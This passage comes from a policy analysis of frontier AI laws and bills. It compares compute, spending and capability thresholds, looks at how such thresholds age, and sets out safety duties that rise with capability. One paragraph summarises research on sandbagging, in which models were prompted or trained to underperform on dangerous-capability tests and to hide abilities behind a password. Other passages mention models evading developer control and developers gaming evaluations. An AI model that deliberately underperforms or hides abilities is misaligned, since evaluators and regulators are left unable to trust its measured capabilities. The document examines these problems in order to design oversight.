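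In *Analyzing SB 27*, a commentary from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) object that the restrictions cover only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its AI research with smaller ones. If the bill made B's developer wait several months before using a new large model for research, the company could train a model of C's size in the meantime and use it immediately. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow.

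The spending condition has a similar fault because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. B's developer spends an average of $4 billion a year on AI. If all of that were research and the company moved just over $3 billion of it to smaller models, it would fall below the $1 billion line and escape the cap on research computing too. The FRONTIER Act is harder to avoid in this way because it counts spending on the development, training, modification, security and evaluation of any AI.

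Lifland and colleagues also criticise SB 27's measure of computing power, which counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several kinds of chip could minimise the share it reports for research by choosing which chips do which work and how to count the operations.

These critics want the bill to pass and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But their argument depends on small models being good enough for AI research. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP can be strong for its time, but that is not direct evidence that it could replace a company's best model in this work.

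They recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. A revised version could use computation and spending only to identify the company, then apply the restrictions to every model the company uses for AI research. The spending test would have to count work on small models too. This would cover a model of C's size inside B's company but not C itself, because the start-up that owns C would not qualify. The start-up could still do research that ended up helping a larger company, which also worries Lifland and colleagues.

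### Measured capability

Under a capability threshold, stricter rules apply when a model shows a specified ability, no matter how its developer trained it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds voluntarily. Each has a safety framework in which certain abilities trigger stronger security and controls on release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). But each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

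A statutory version needs more detail than a computation threshold. Somebody has to decide:

- which abilities count, such as breaking into a well-defended network
- which tasks represent each ability, and what score is high enough
- which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make and how much computation it may use
- whether testers first remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests
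- who runs the test, and when they must repeat it

The number of attempts allowed per task can by itself determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate, the same model falls below it with one attempt per task and exceeds it with ten. For network intrusion, ten attempts may be the more realistic test, because an attacker can usually try again.

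Chance also affects whether a model reaches the threshold. If a model's true success rate is 55 percent and the test has 40 tasks, it will score below 50 percent about one time in five. A developer that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would have roughly an even chance of staying under a 50 percent threshold. The law should therefore require developers to report every run or have someone else do the testing.

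Developers could also cheat by testing a version without tools, running the tests just before a final round of training, or training the model to do badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that simple instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus underperform on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless a user supplied a password. An outside tester who saw only the low scores might not suspect anything. Testers are more likely to find a hidden ability if they can examine the training records and retrain a copy of the model, so a statute should give them the right to do both.

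The legislature could write the list of dangerous abilities itself or leave it to a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues see advantages in an expert regulator that can revise the list as it learns, but warn that the regulator may keep adding abilities until the rules burden harmless models. Congress often limits such discretion by listing factors that an agency must consider. Here the factors could include the scale and probability of the possible harm, although people would argue about both estimates.

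A relative threshold avoids the list by comparing models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. System C would probably qualify because it nearly matches B. The test is a poor measure of danger, though, because a model that could help someone make a weapon would leave the category as others overtook it, while remaining just as dangerous.

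None of these tests can produce a result before training starts, but they can before it ends. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a regulator could require tests on them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest more frequent tests of this kind, along with experiments on small versions of the model before the full run begins. Testing B after every 10²⁶ FLOP would mean a test about every 29 days. If an early copy showed a dangerous ability, the developer would have to stop or add safeguards before continuing.

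### Combining thresholds

The table shows how each threshold applies to the four test systems, assuming that B's developer spends at least $1 billion a year on research with large models.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption: 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the Act covers it |
| EU designation | No | Already covered | Possible | Already presumed, if the Act covers it |
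| FRONTIER Act, bottom tier: 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier: 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 53, heavier duties: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AB 1, strongest duties: 10²⁵ FLOP and $100 million annual spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 27: 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion annual spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
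| Performance within a year of the best | No | Probably | Probably | Yes, if someone tests it |
| Test for a dangerous ability | No | Depends on the test | Probably the same as B | Probably, if someone tests it |

The thresholds based on computation and money all include B and D and leave out C, so adding more of them would not help with C. The capability tests treat C more sensibly, but they depend on somebody testing D, and its developer might not tell anyone about it. The two kinds of threshold have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to use both.

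A California ballot measure that the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed in January would regulate a company only if it met tests of scale, such as its valuation or spending, and also controlled a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. Requiring both keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a company that fails either test is exempt, so a start-up too small to meet the tests of scale might remain exempt however dangerous its model became.

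A better arrangement would use the thresholds in sequence. A developer that planned a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or spent heavily on AI research, would have to notify the regulator and submit its models for testing, including those it kept for its own use. The test results would then decide which models came under the strictest safety standards. B and D would have to be tested because of their training computation, and B's developer could not avoid testing by moving its research to smaller models. The regulator would also need a power like the EU's to designate C.

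A low first-stage threshold would cover some harmless models. Mowshowitz supports AB 1's lower line of 10²⁵ FLOP, but moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would raise the number of covered models from about three to about eighteen, based on Epoch AI's May estimates. That seems acceptable if the first duty is only to notify and take part in tests, but much harder to justify if crossing the line immediately brings a licence requirement or a ban.

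Anderljung and colleagues would give small and academic developers a clear exemption, perhaps for every model below 10²⁶ FLOP, so that they need not worry about the rules. This would exempt C along with hundreds of harmless models. A drafter could keep most of the exemption's benefit by making it provisional, so that a small developer had no obligations until the regulator notified it in writing that its model needed testing.

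## Keeping the threshold and the standards up to date

A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP may suit the models that exist when a legislature chooses it. Developers then find ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. A statute with such a threshold needs some way to change it, and existing laws and bills differ on who may do so and whether they may raise or lower it.

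### How quickly a fixed number ages

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every h months. An ability that costs C FLOP on the day a law passes will cost this much t months later:

C × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP when the law is enacted will require one-eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two years later. A developer using the newer methods could then reach the level of ability that worried the legislature while staying far below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

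The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which is wide enough to matter to a drafter:

| Halving time | Cost after two years of an ability that first cost 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until it costs 10²⁵ FLOP |
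|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 47 months |

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks and found rates of algorithmic progress that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains up to 2023 came from a change in model design that helps large models much more than small ones. If that pattern holds, a threshold at 10²³ FLOP should go out of date more slowly than one at 10²⁶. None of these estimates covers a period in which AI did most of the research, and a system like D could shorten the halving time considerably.

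Money thresholds also go out of date, but much more slowly. At 3 percent inflation, SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would lose half its real value in about 23 years.

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets, on the other hand, push more models over a fixed compute threshold. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost $25 million in 2028, and many more companies will be able to afford one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ and about eighteen above 10²⁵.

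If the legislature's aim is to cover models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as those models grow. A statute that doesn't state its aim leaves the regulator to decide whether to lower or raise the threshold.

A legislature could avoid updates by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which a developer may keep secret, as D's developer might. The threshold also rises as the largest run grows, so it suits only the second aim.

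### Who may change the number

| Instrument | Who acts | Direction | Delay built into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2938 | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress approves by joint resolution | Either | No deadline for Congress to vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | At least 180 days after the final rule |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | Three months for objections, which either can extend by three |
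| SB 53, California | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Either | Usually until the next 1 January |

Under the U.S. Senate bill S.2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an "advanced" system, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution passes through both chambers and goes to the President, like any other bill. Congress can already change its own statutes, so the clause mainly gives it an expert proposal to vote on. The bill gives that proposal no fast track, so a minority in the Senate could block it by refusing to end debate. However, the Secretary could propose a completely different kind of test, such as one based on measured abilities, while the FRONTIER Act lets its regulator change only the amounts.

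The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary more independence, but only to "increase" the computation, revenue and spending thresholds, which the official must review at least every two years. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These criteria don't fit the power very well, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot do.

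The one-way rule is meant to stop an agency from extending its own reach, so any company that the bill originally left out can rely on staying out until Congress votes again or the company trains a larger model. But a mistaken increase would be very hard to reverse, and Collingridge advised against errors of that kind. If the regulator raised the threshold to 10²⁷ because too many harmless models had crossed 10²⁶, both B and D would fall below it. If D then proved dangerous, only Congress could bring it back under the bill.

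Protecting small companies is also a weaker justification than it seems, because the heavier duties already have their own revenue and spending tests. A lower computation threshold would subject most start-ups only to the bottom tier's duties. Rep. Trahan issued a section-by-section summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Anyone using the newer version will want to check whether it changes "increase" to "adjust".

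Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that can change only non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97 of the Act as adopted, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within the objection period.

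The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that amended other parts of the AI Act, left Article 51 unchanged, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. At the eight-month rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when negotiators settled on that threshold in December 2023 would now take about 4 × 10²³. The Commission may still have been right not to act, because the EU's upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and those have grown. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so an old threshold does less harm in the EU than it would in a law with no such power.

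The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apparently give an official the widest discretion. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the secretary of the new AI department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, and that the threshold could change as the technology advanced. The 10²⁵ figure that Stan reports may therefore be only the starting point. The Sanders and Casar summary of 3 September mentions a pause on advanced AI until the new agency has rules, but no moving threshold. The secretary's authority could keep the pause up to date with the technology, but it would also let one official decide which companies needed permission to work.

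### Updating the standards as well

A correct threshold is of little use if the standards attached to it are out of date. The U.S. House of Representatives bill handles the standards separately from the threshold and more flexibly. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks every year and could tighten or loosen them.

The bill also makes auditors responsible for some of the updating. An organisation applying for a licence to assess the largest developers must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with AI development. The Under Secretary's regulations must provide for revoking a licence if technology has made the holder's methods obsolete. This would give auditors a commercial reason to modernise without waiting for a new rule. But it is hard to prove that a method is obsolete before it has missed something, and a regulator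 with few licensed auditors may hesitate to remove one.

Frameworks must also incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, so the legal standard can rise automatically as practices improve. But where a handful of companies do most of the work in a field, they also largely determine what is widely accepted. If they all relaxed a practice together, the legal standard might fall too.

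### California's correction by new legislation

California's SB 53 set its computation threshold at 10²⁶ operations in September 2025. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset its threshold from 2027. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and leaves the decision to the legislature. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, in December 2026, a few weeks before the first recommendations were due.

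The quick response is a reason to leave the threshold to legislators. They could also correct other faults in the same bill, which a regulator with power over only the threshold could not do. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that AB 1 would cover more companies and more of the work of developing a model. Mowshowitz thinks the bill brings SB 53 closer to what the law should have been, so the lower threshold may be partly a correction of the 2025 compromise and not only a response to technical change.

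If AB 1 passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about ten over that period. The new threshold would therefore only restore the coverage that SB 53 had when it was signed, and that coverage would then shrink in the same way.

This method also needs a legislature that is free to act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI, and amending California's law doesn't change the law in the other two. The draft Great American AI Act would stop all three from regulating model development for three years. In that time, at the eight-month halving rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 23, and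 only the federal government could respond.

### How much Congress can delegate

Faster updating usually means giving more power to a regulator, and American courts limit how Congress may do this. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand over its power to make law. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient. The Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a scheme that lets an agency set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies.

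The FRONTIER Act's updating clause would probably survive a constitutional challenge because it states an aim and lists factors to consider. A power to define "advanced" AI however the Secretary likes would be more open to challenge, especially with prison sentences attached. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, which made dealing in it a crime. But the Attorney General first had to find that this was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety" and weigh factors that Congress had listed. The Ban Act could include similar limits.

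Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes certain decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), finding that an old clean-air provision did not clearly let the agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. A court could raise the same objection if a regulator relied on a general power to make "necessary" rules to bring hundreds more AI companies under a licensing scheme. A clause that expressly allowed the regulator to lower the threshold would be much safer.

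*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects how courts would interpret the wording that accompanies the numerical threshold. The Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the best reading for themselves. If a developer disputed whether its model was "designed for generality of output", the Commerce Department's view might inform the court but would not bind it. The Court also recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, in which case courts check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Adding "as the Under Secretary defines by regulation" could therefore let the agency settle the definition within those limits. This is a stronger version of Bullock's advice to put enforcement powers in the statute instead of hoping that an agency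 can infer them.

Congress also cannot copy the EU's method of control, which lets the European Parliament block a delegated act by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress could not cancel an executive decision this way, because legislative action must pass both chambers and go to the President. To provide a legislative check, an American bill has to use something like S.2938's joint resolution, or the much faster option of letting the rule take effect unless Congress passes a law against it.

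A workable clause might let the regulator move the computation threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP to cover models that present catastrophic risk, provided it publishes its reasons. The limits would keep the important choice with Congress. At the eight-month rate, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ and followed a fixed level of danger would reach the lower limit after about four and a half years, so Congress would have to revisit the clause by then.

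### Expiry dates

Under a sunset clause in S.2938, the evaluation programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The usual argument for sunset clauses is that legislators rarely revisit a law unless they face a deadline. A sunset clause makes those who want to keep a law argue for it, which seems fair when the rules were written with poor information. It can also win votes from members who would accept an experiment but not a permanent agency.

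However, seven years is a long time to keep a fixed threshold. At the eight-month rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP of training at enactment would need about 7 × 10²² by the end, less than was used to train System A, the speech transcriber. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows that an expiry date can't replace regular updates. S.2938 partly addresses this by requiring the Energy Secretary's yearly plan for permanent oversight to propose ways to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

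The main argument against expiry is that a useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress restored it about six weeks later. A similar gap in an AI testing programme might coincide with the release of an important model. Companies that dislike a rule may also delay investing in compliance as the expiry date approaches. Opponents without enough support to repeal the law can also end it by preventing a vote on renewal.

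Sunsets are especially unsuited to conditional provisions, because a rule reserved for superhuman systems could expire without ever applying to one. If Congress enacted S.2938 in July 2027, its programme would end in July 2034. Superhuman systems would have arrived by then on the AI Futures Project's forecast, but the date in the survey by Grace and colleagues is 13 years later.

The clause in S.2938 also ends only "the program". The statute would still require developers to take part in the programme, ban release by those that don't, and impose the daily fine, even though the programme no longer existed. A drafter should list every provision that is to end with the programme.

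The EU instead makes renewal the default. The Commission's power to change the thresholds lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. This seems better suited to a power that regulators may need urgently, since it does not lapse if legislators fail to act. Requiring a fresh vote is easier to defend for a severe restriction, such as a ban on training.

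### Signs that a provision has gone stale

The clearest sign of a fault in the law is an event that it should obviously have covered but perhaps did not, such as the Hugging Face attack in the case of SB 53's reporting duty. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes AB 1's wider definition as a way to cover the loss-of-control incidents of the summer of 2026. But waiting for incidents to reveal faults can allow serious harm, and a regulator could look for some of the faults beforehand.

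It could test a few models just below the threshold every year. If they showed dangerous abilities about as often as models just above it, the threshold would no longer separate the two groups, and System C would be an early warning. A cluster of training runs at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would suggest that developers were sizing their models to stay under a 10²⁶ threshold. A threshold is probably too low if tests of newly covered models almost never find anything dangerous, or if the Commission accepts most of providers' arguments against the EU's presumption.

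A standard may be out of date when every model gets nearly full marks on a required test, or every framework passes its audit. The companies may have become safer, or the test may have become too easy. Evaluators can find out which by trying a harder test on the same models.

The FRONTIER Act's two-yearly review would miss half of these signs, because the Under Secretary has to determine only "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. Congress could instead require the review to report how many models fall above and below the threshold, what tests found in both groups, and whether the threshold should go up or down. That would be useful even if only Congress could lower the threshold.

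## Setting safety duties that rise with capability

Most duties that current laws and bills place on AI developers involve producing information, such as describing a model, publishing a plan for managing its risks, or reporting accidents. Few require the model itself to be safe. Legislators who expect much stronger systems have to decide which duties should apply to every developer, which should apply only to the most capable models, and what to require for abilities that no model has yet shown.

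### Reserving a higher standard

An ordinary duty might require the developers of B and C to record how they trained and tested their models. A stricter one, for the most capable models, might require developers to test for weapons-related abilities and protect the weights from theft. A reserved duty would go further. It might require that, before anyone runs a model able to do AI research without people, its developer have security good enough to resist a foreign intelligence service and a tested way to shut the model down. If D turned out to have that ability, its developer would owe the duty immediately.

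A reserved duty works only if the law specifies an ability and a safeguard, and someone other than the developer decides whether the model has that ability. Neither the EU AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act contains such a duty. The EU Act has two levels. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers rise with a company's revenue and spending, so its duties are no stricter for D than for B.

A statement on Jay Obernolte's office website defends the bill's choice to tie coverage to research spending, saying it lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue more generally that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Covering developers suits duties that a company performs once for all its models, such as securing its data centres or protecting whistleblowers.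 It works less well for deciding which extra safeguards D needs, because the company's size is the same whether or not it has built D.

### Duties at each stage of a model's life

Before training, a company can still avoid a risk cheaply, but it has no model to test. The useful duties at this stage are to notify the regulator, plan security and decide which test results would make the company stop. The FRONTIER Act does little at this stage. It would forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and need not mention the planned model.

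The next stage is internal use, the only use D will ever have. California's AB 1 would require a developer to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 53 is looser. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. The FRONTIER Act uses the same interval. D could therefore do three months of AI research before an official read anything about it.

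Once a developer releases an open model's weights, it can't stop them from spreading. The FRONTIER Act requires a public transparency report "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company could publish the report and the weights at the same time. A drafter who wanted officials to read the report before release would have to add a waiting period.

After release, developers' main duties are to report incidents and keep reviewing their safeguards. Reporting deadlines have become shorter. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, and AB 1 would allow 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a faulty product, but it is a long time if AI agents are still active on somebody else's network.

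### The EU's two levels and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets the basic duties for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Both articles are short, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can comply. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

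| Subject | Article 53: all general-purpose models | Article 55: models with systemic risk | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation for regulators; information for companies that build on the model | No addition | A safety framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market |
| Copyright and data | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | No addition | Not covered |
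| Testing | A record of testing | Evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Independent outside evaluators in most cases; lighter tests during development |
| Risk | No duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Set risk tiers, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Incidents | No duty | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
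| Security | No duty | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | State which attackers the security must withstand |

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is the closest thing in European rules to a reserved standard. B's developer would have to say now what further ability would put B's successor in a higher tier, and what the developer would do then. But each company defines its own tiers, so two companies may set them at very different levels.

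The Code is voluntary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that signing it can count as evidence of good faith and may make dealings with the AI Office smoother. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and show that its own methods are adequate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

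The Code also helps with a drafting fault in the Act. Article 55 requires model developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. A company that has not signed the Code could dispute whether it had to report an event involving its model.

Another gap is that developers are exempt from Article 53's documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and don't make money from it, unless the model poses systemic risk. If System C's developer released it that way, the Commission could not rely on technical documentation to discover that C nearly matches B. The exemption would end if the Commission designated C as posing systemic risk.

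### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American laws and bills define the harm they aim to prevent with figures. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

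- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 uses the same two figures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the first as more than fifty deaths, but the law also counts serious injuries, which makes its definition much wider.

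The words "single incident" matter as much as the figures. If a model helped twenty attackers who each killed ten people, 200 people would die without any one incident passing 50 deaths. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 left those words out. The FRONTIER Act restored them in July. A drafter could keep the phrase and add "or a series of related incidents".

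The figures also exclude most of what has gone wrong so far. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and SB 53 requires a report of loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why nobody is sure that the attack was reportable. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", but it makes it reportable even if nobody is injured, which seems better. A high figure makes sense for deciding which risks justify expensive precautions, but a regulator needs to hear about accidents that were nearly catastrophic.

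### The FRONTIER Act's cumulative tiers

The table lists the duties that each tier in the July text adds.

| Tier | Duties added |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risk from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
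| Very large frontier developer | Retain a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously and report at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get a perfect audit. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Only the largest developers need a verifier. The research company in the earlier example, with $3 billion of spending and no sales, would need neither an auditor nor a verifier.

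A verifier that finds a weakness recommends corrective action and sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the Under Secretary receives this opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier later learns something that overturns its earlier finding, such as a new ability in the model, it must report again within seven days. These rules apply to internal use of a model as well as its release.

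However, the bill does not directly require the company to do what the verifier recommends. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation if it fails to hire a verifier, give it access, answer its report or publish the results, but no clause makes it an offence to have inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's regulations must say when corrective action becomes mandatory, so an energetic Under Secretary might use them to require adequate safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if catastrophe were imminent. For serious but less urgent weaknesses, the bill relies mostly on publicity. A safety duty could be created by adding one sentence that requires the company to carry out the verifier's corrective actions or persuade the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

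### Recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk

AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. This is an important change from SB 53, which counts a risk only if it could lead to the stated casualties or damage in one of several specified ways. If a company used D to speed up its research, that use would injure nobody. Under SB 53, its lawyers could argue that D posed no catastrophic risk because any later harm would come from D's successors, which did not exist yet.

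If the law names the process as a risk in itself, nobody has to prove each step from faster research to eventual harm. Together with AB 1's requirement of an assessment before internal use, this would require D's developer to consider how D could affect the pace of its research before using D internally.

The objection is that AI already helps with AI research in every large laboratory, so a loose definition could classify ordinary programming tools as catastrophic risks. The definition should therefore depend on how much of the research AI does without people, or how much it speeds up the research. Companies have already tried to write such definitions in their safety frameworks.

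### From company frameworks to law

In a typical framework, a company promises that if a model can do X, safeguard Y will be in place. Anthropic published an early version in 2023, with AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a clear example of safety duties that rise with capability. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields.

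| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
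| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. If D can do AI research without people, it would be at the Critical level, and its developer would have to halt further development under this framework.

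SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both make a large developer's promises binding by requiring it to comply with the framework it publishes. The developer can still revise the framework, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days. In its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that bound all the competitors would remove most of the reason for that clause.

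The duties would also cover a wider range of harms. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The statutory thresholds are at least a hundred times lower for damage and at least about twenty times lower for casualties, so a company could not comply simply by relabeling its existing framework.

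Making a company's safety commitments legally binding also gives it a reason to keep them vague. A company that writes "we will not release a model that scores above 20 percent on this test" can be fined for releasing one that scores 21, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "take appropriate measures." xAI's bare-bones framework suggests that this danger is real. The danger is also the strongest reason for letting somebody outside the company set the minimum contents of a framework.

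Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says that over the past year developers have backslid on safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. ARI's own blueprint, published in August, would keep companies' current frameworks but hold them to minimum federal standards.

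The July FRONTIER Act partly does this by telling the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. But the Act mostly requires a framework to include information on how the developer manages its risks. A company could argue that the Under Secretary may demand a fuller explanation but not a particular safeguard. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to be able to require particular safeguards, the Act should grant that power explicitly.

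### Government standards, principles and rules

The SAFE AI Act would have federal officials write the safety standards. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill is meant to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise". A government standard would let officials compare B with a competitor's model on the same scale, and it would stop a developer from writing itself an easier one.

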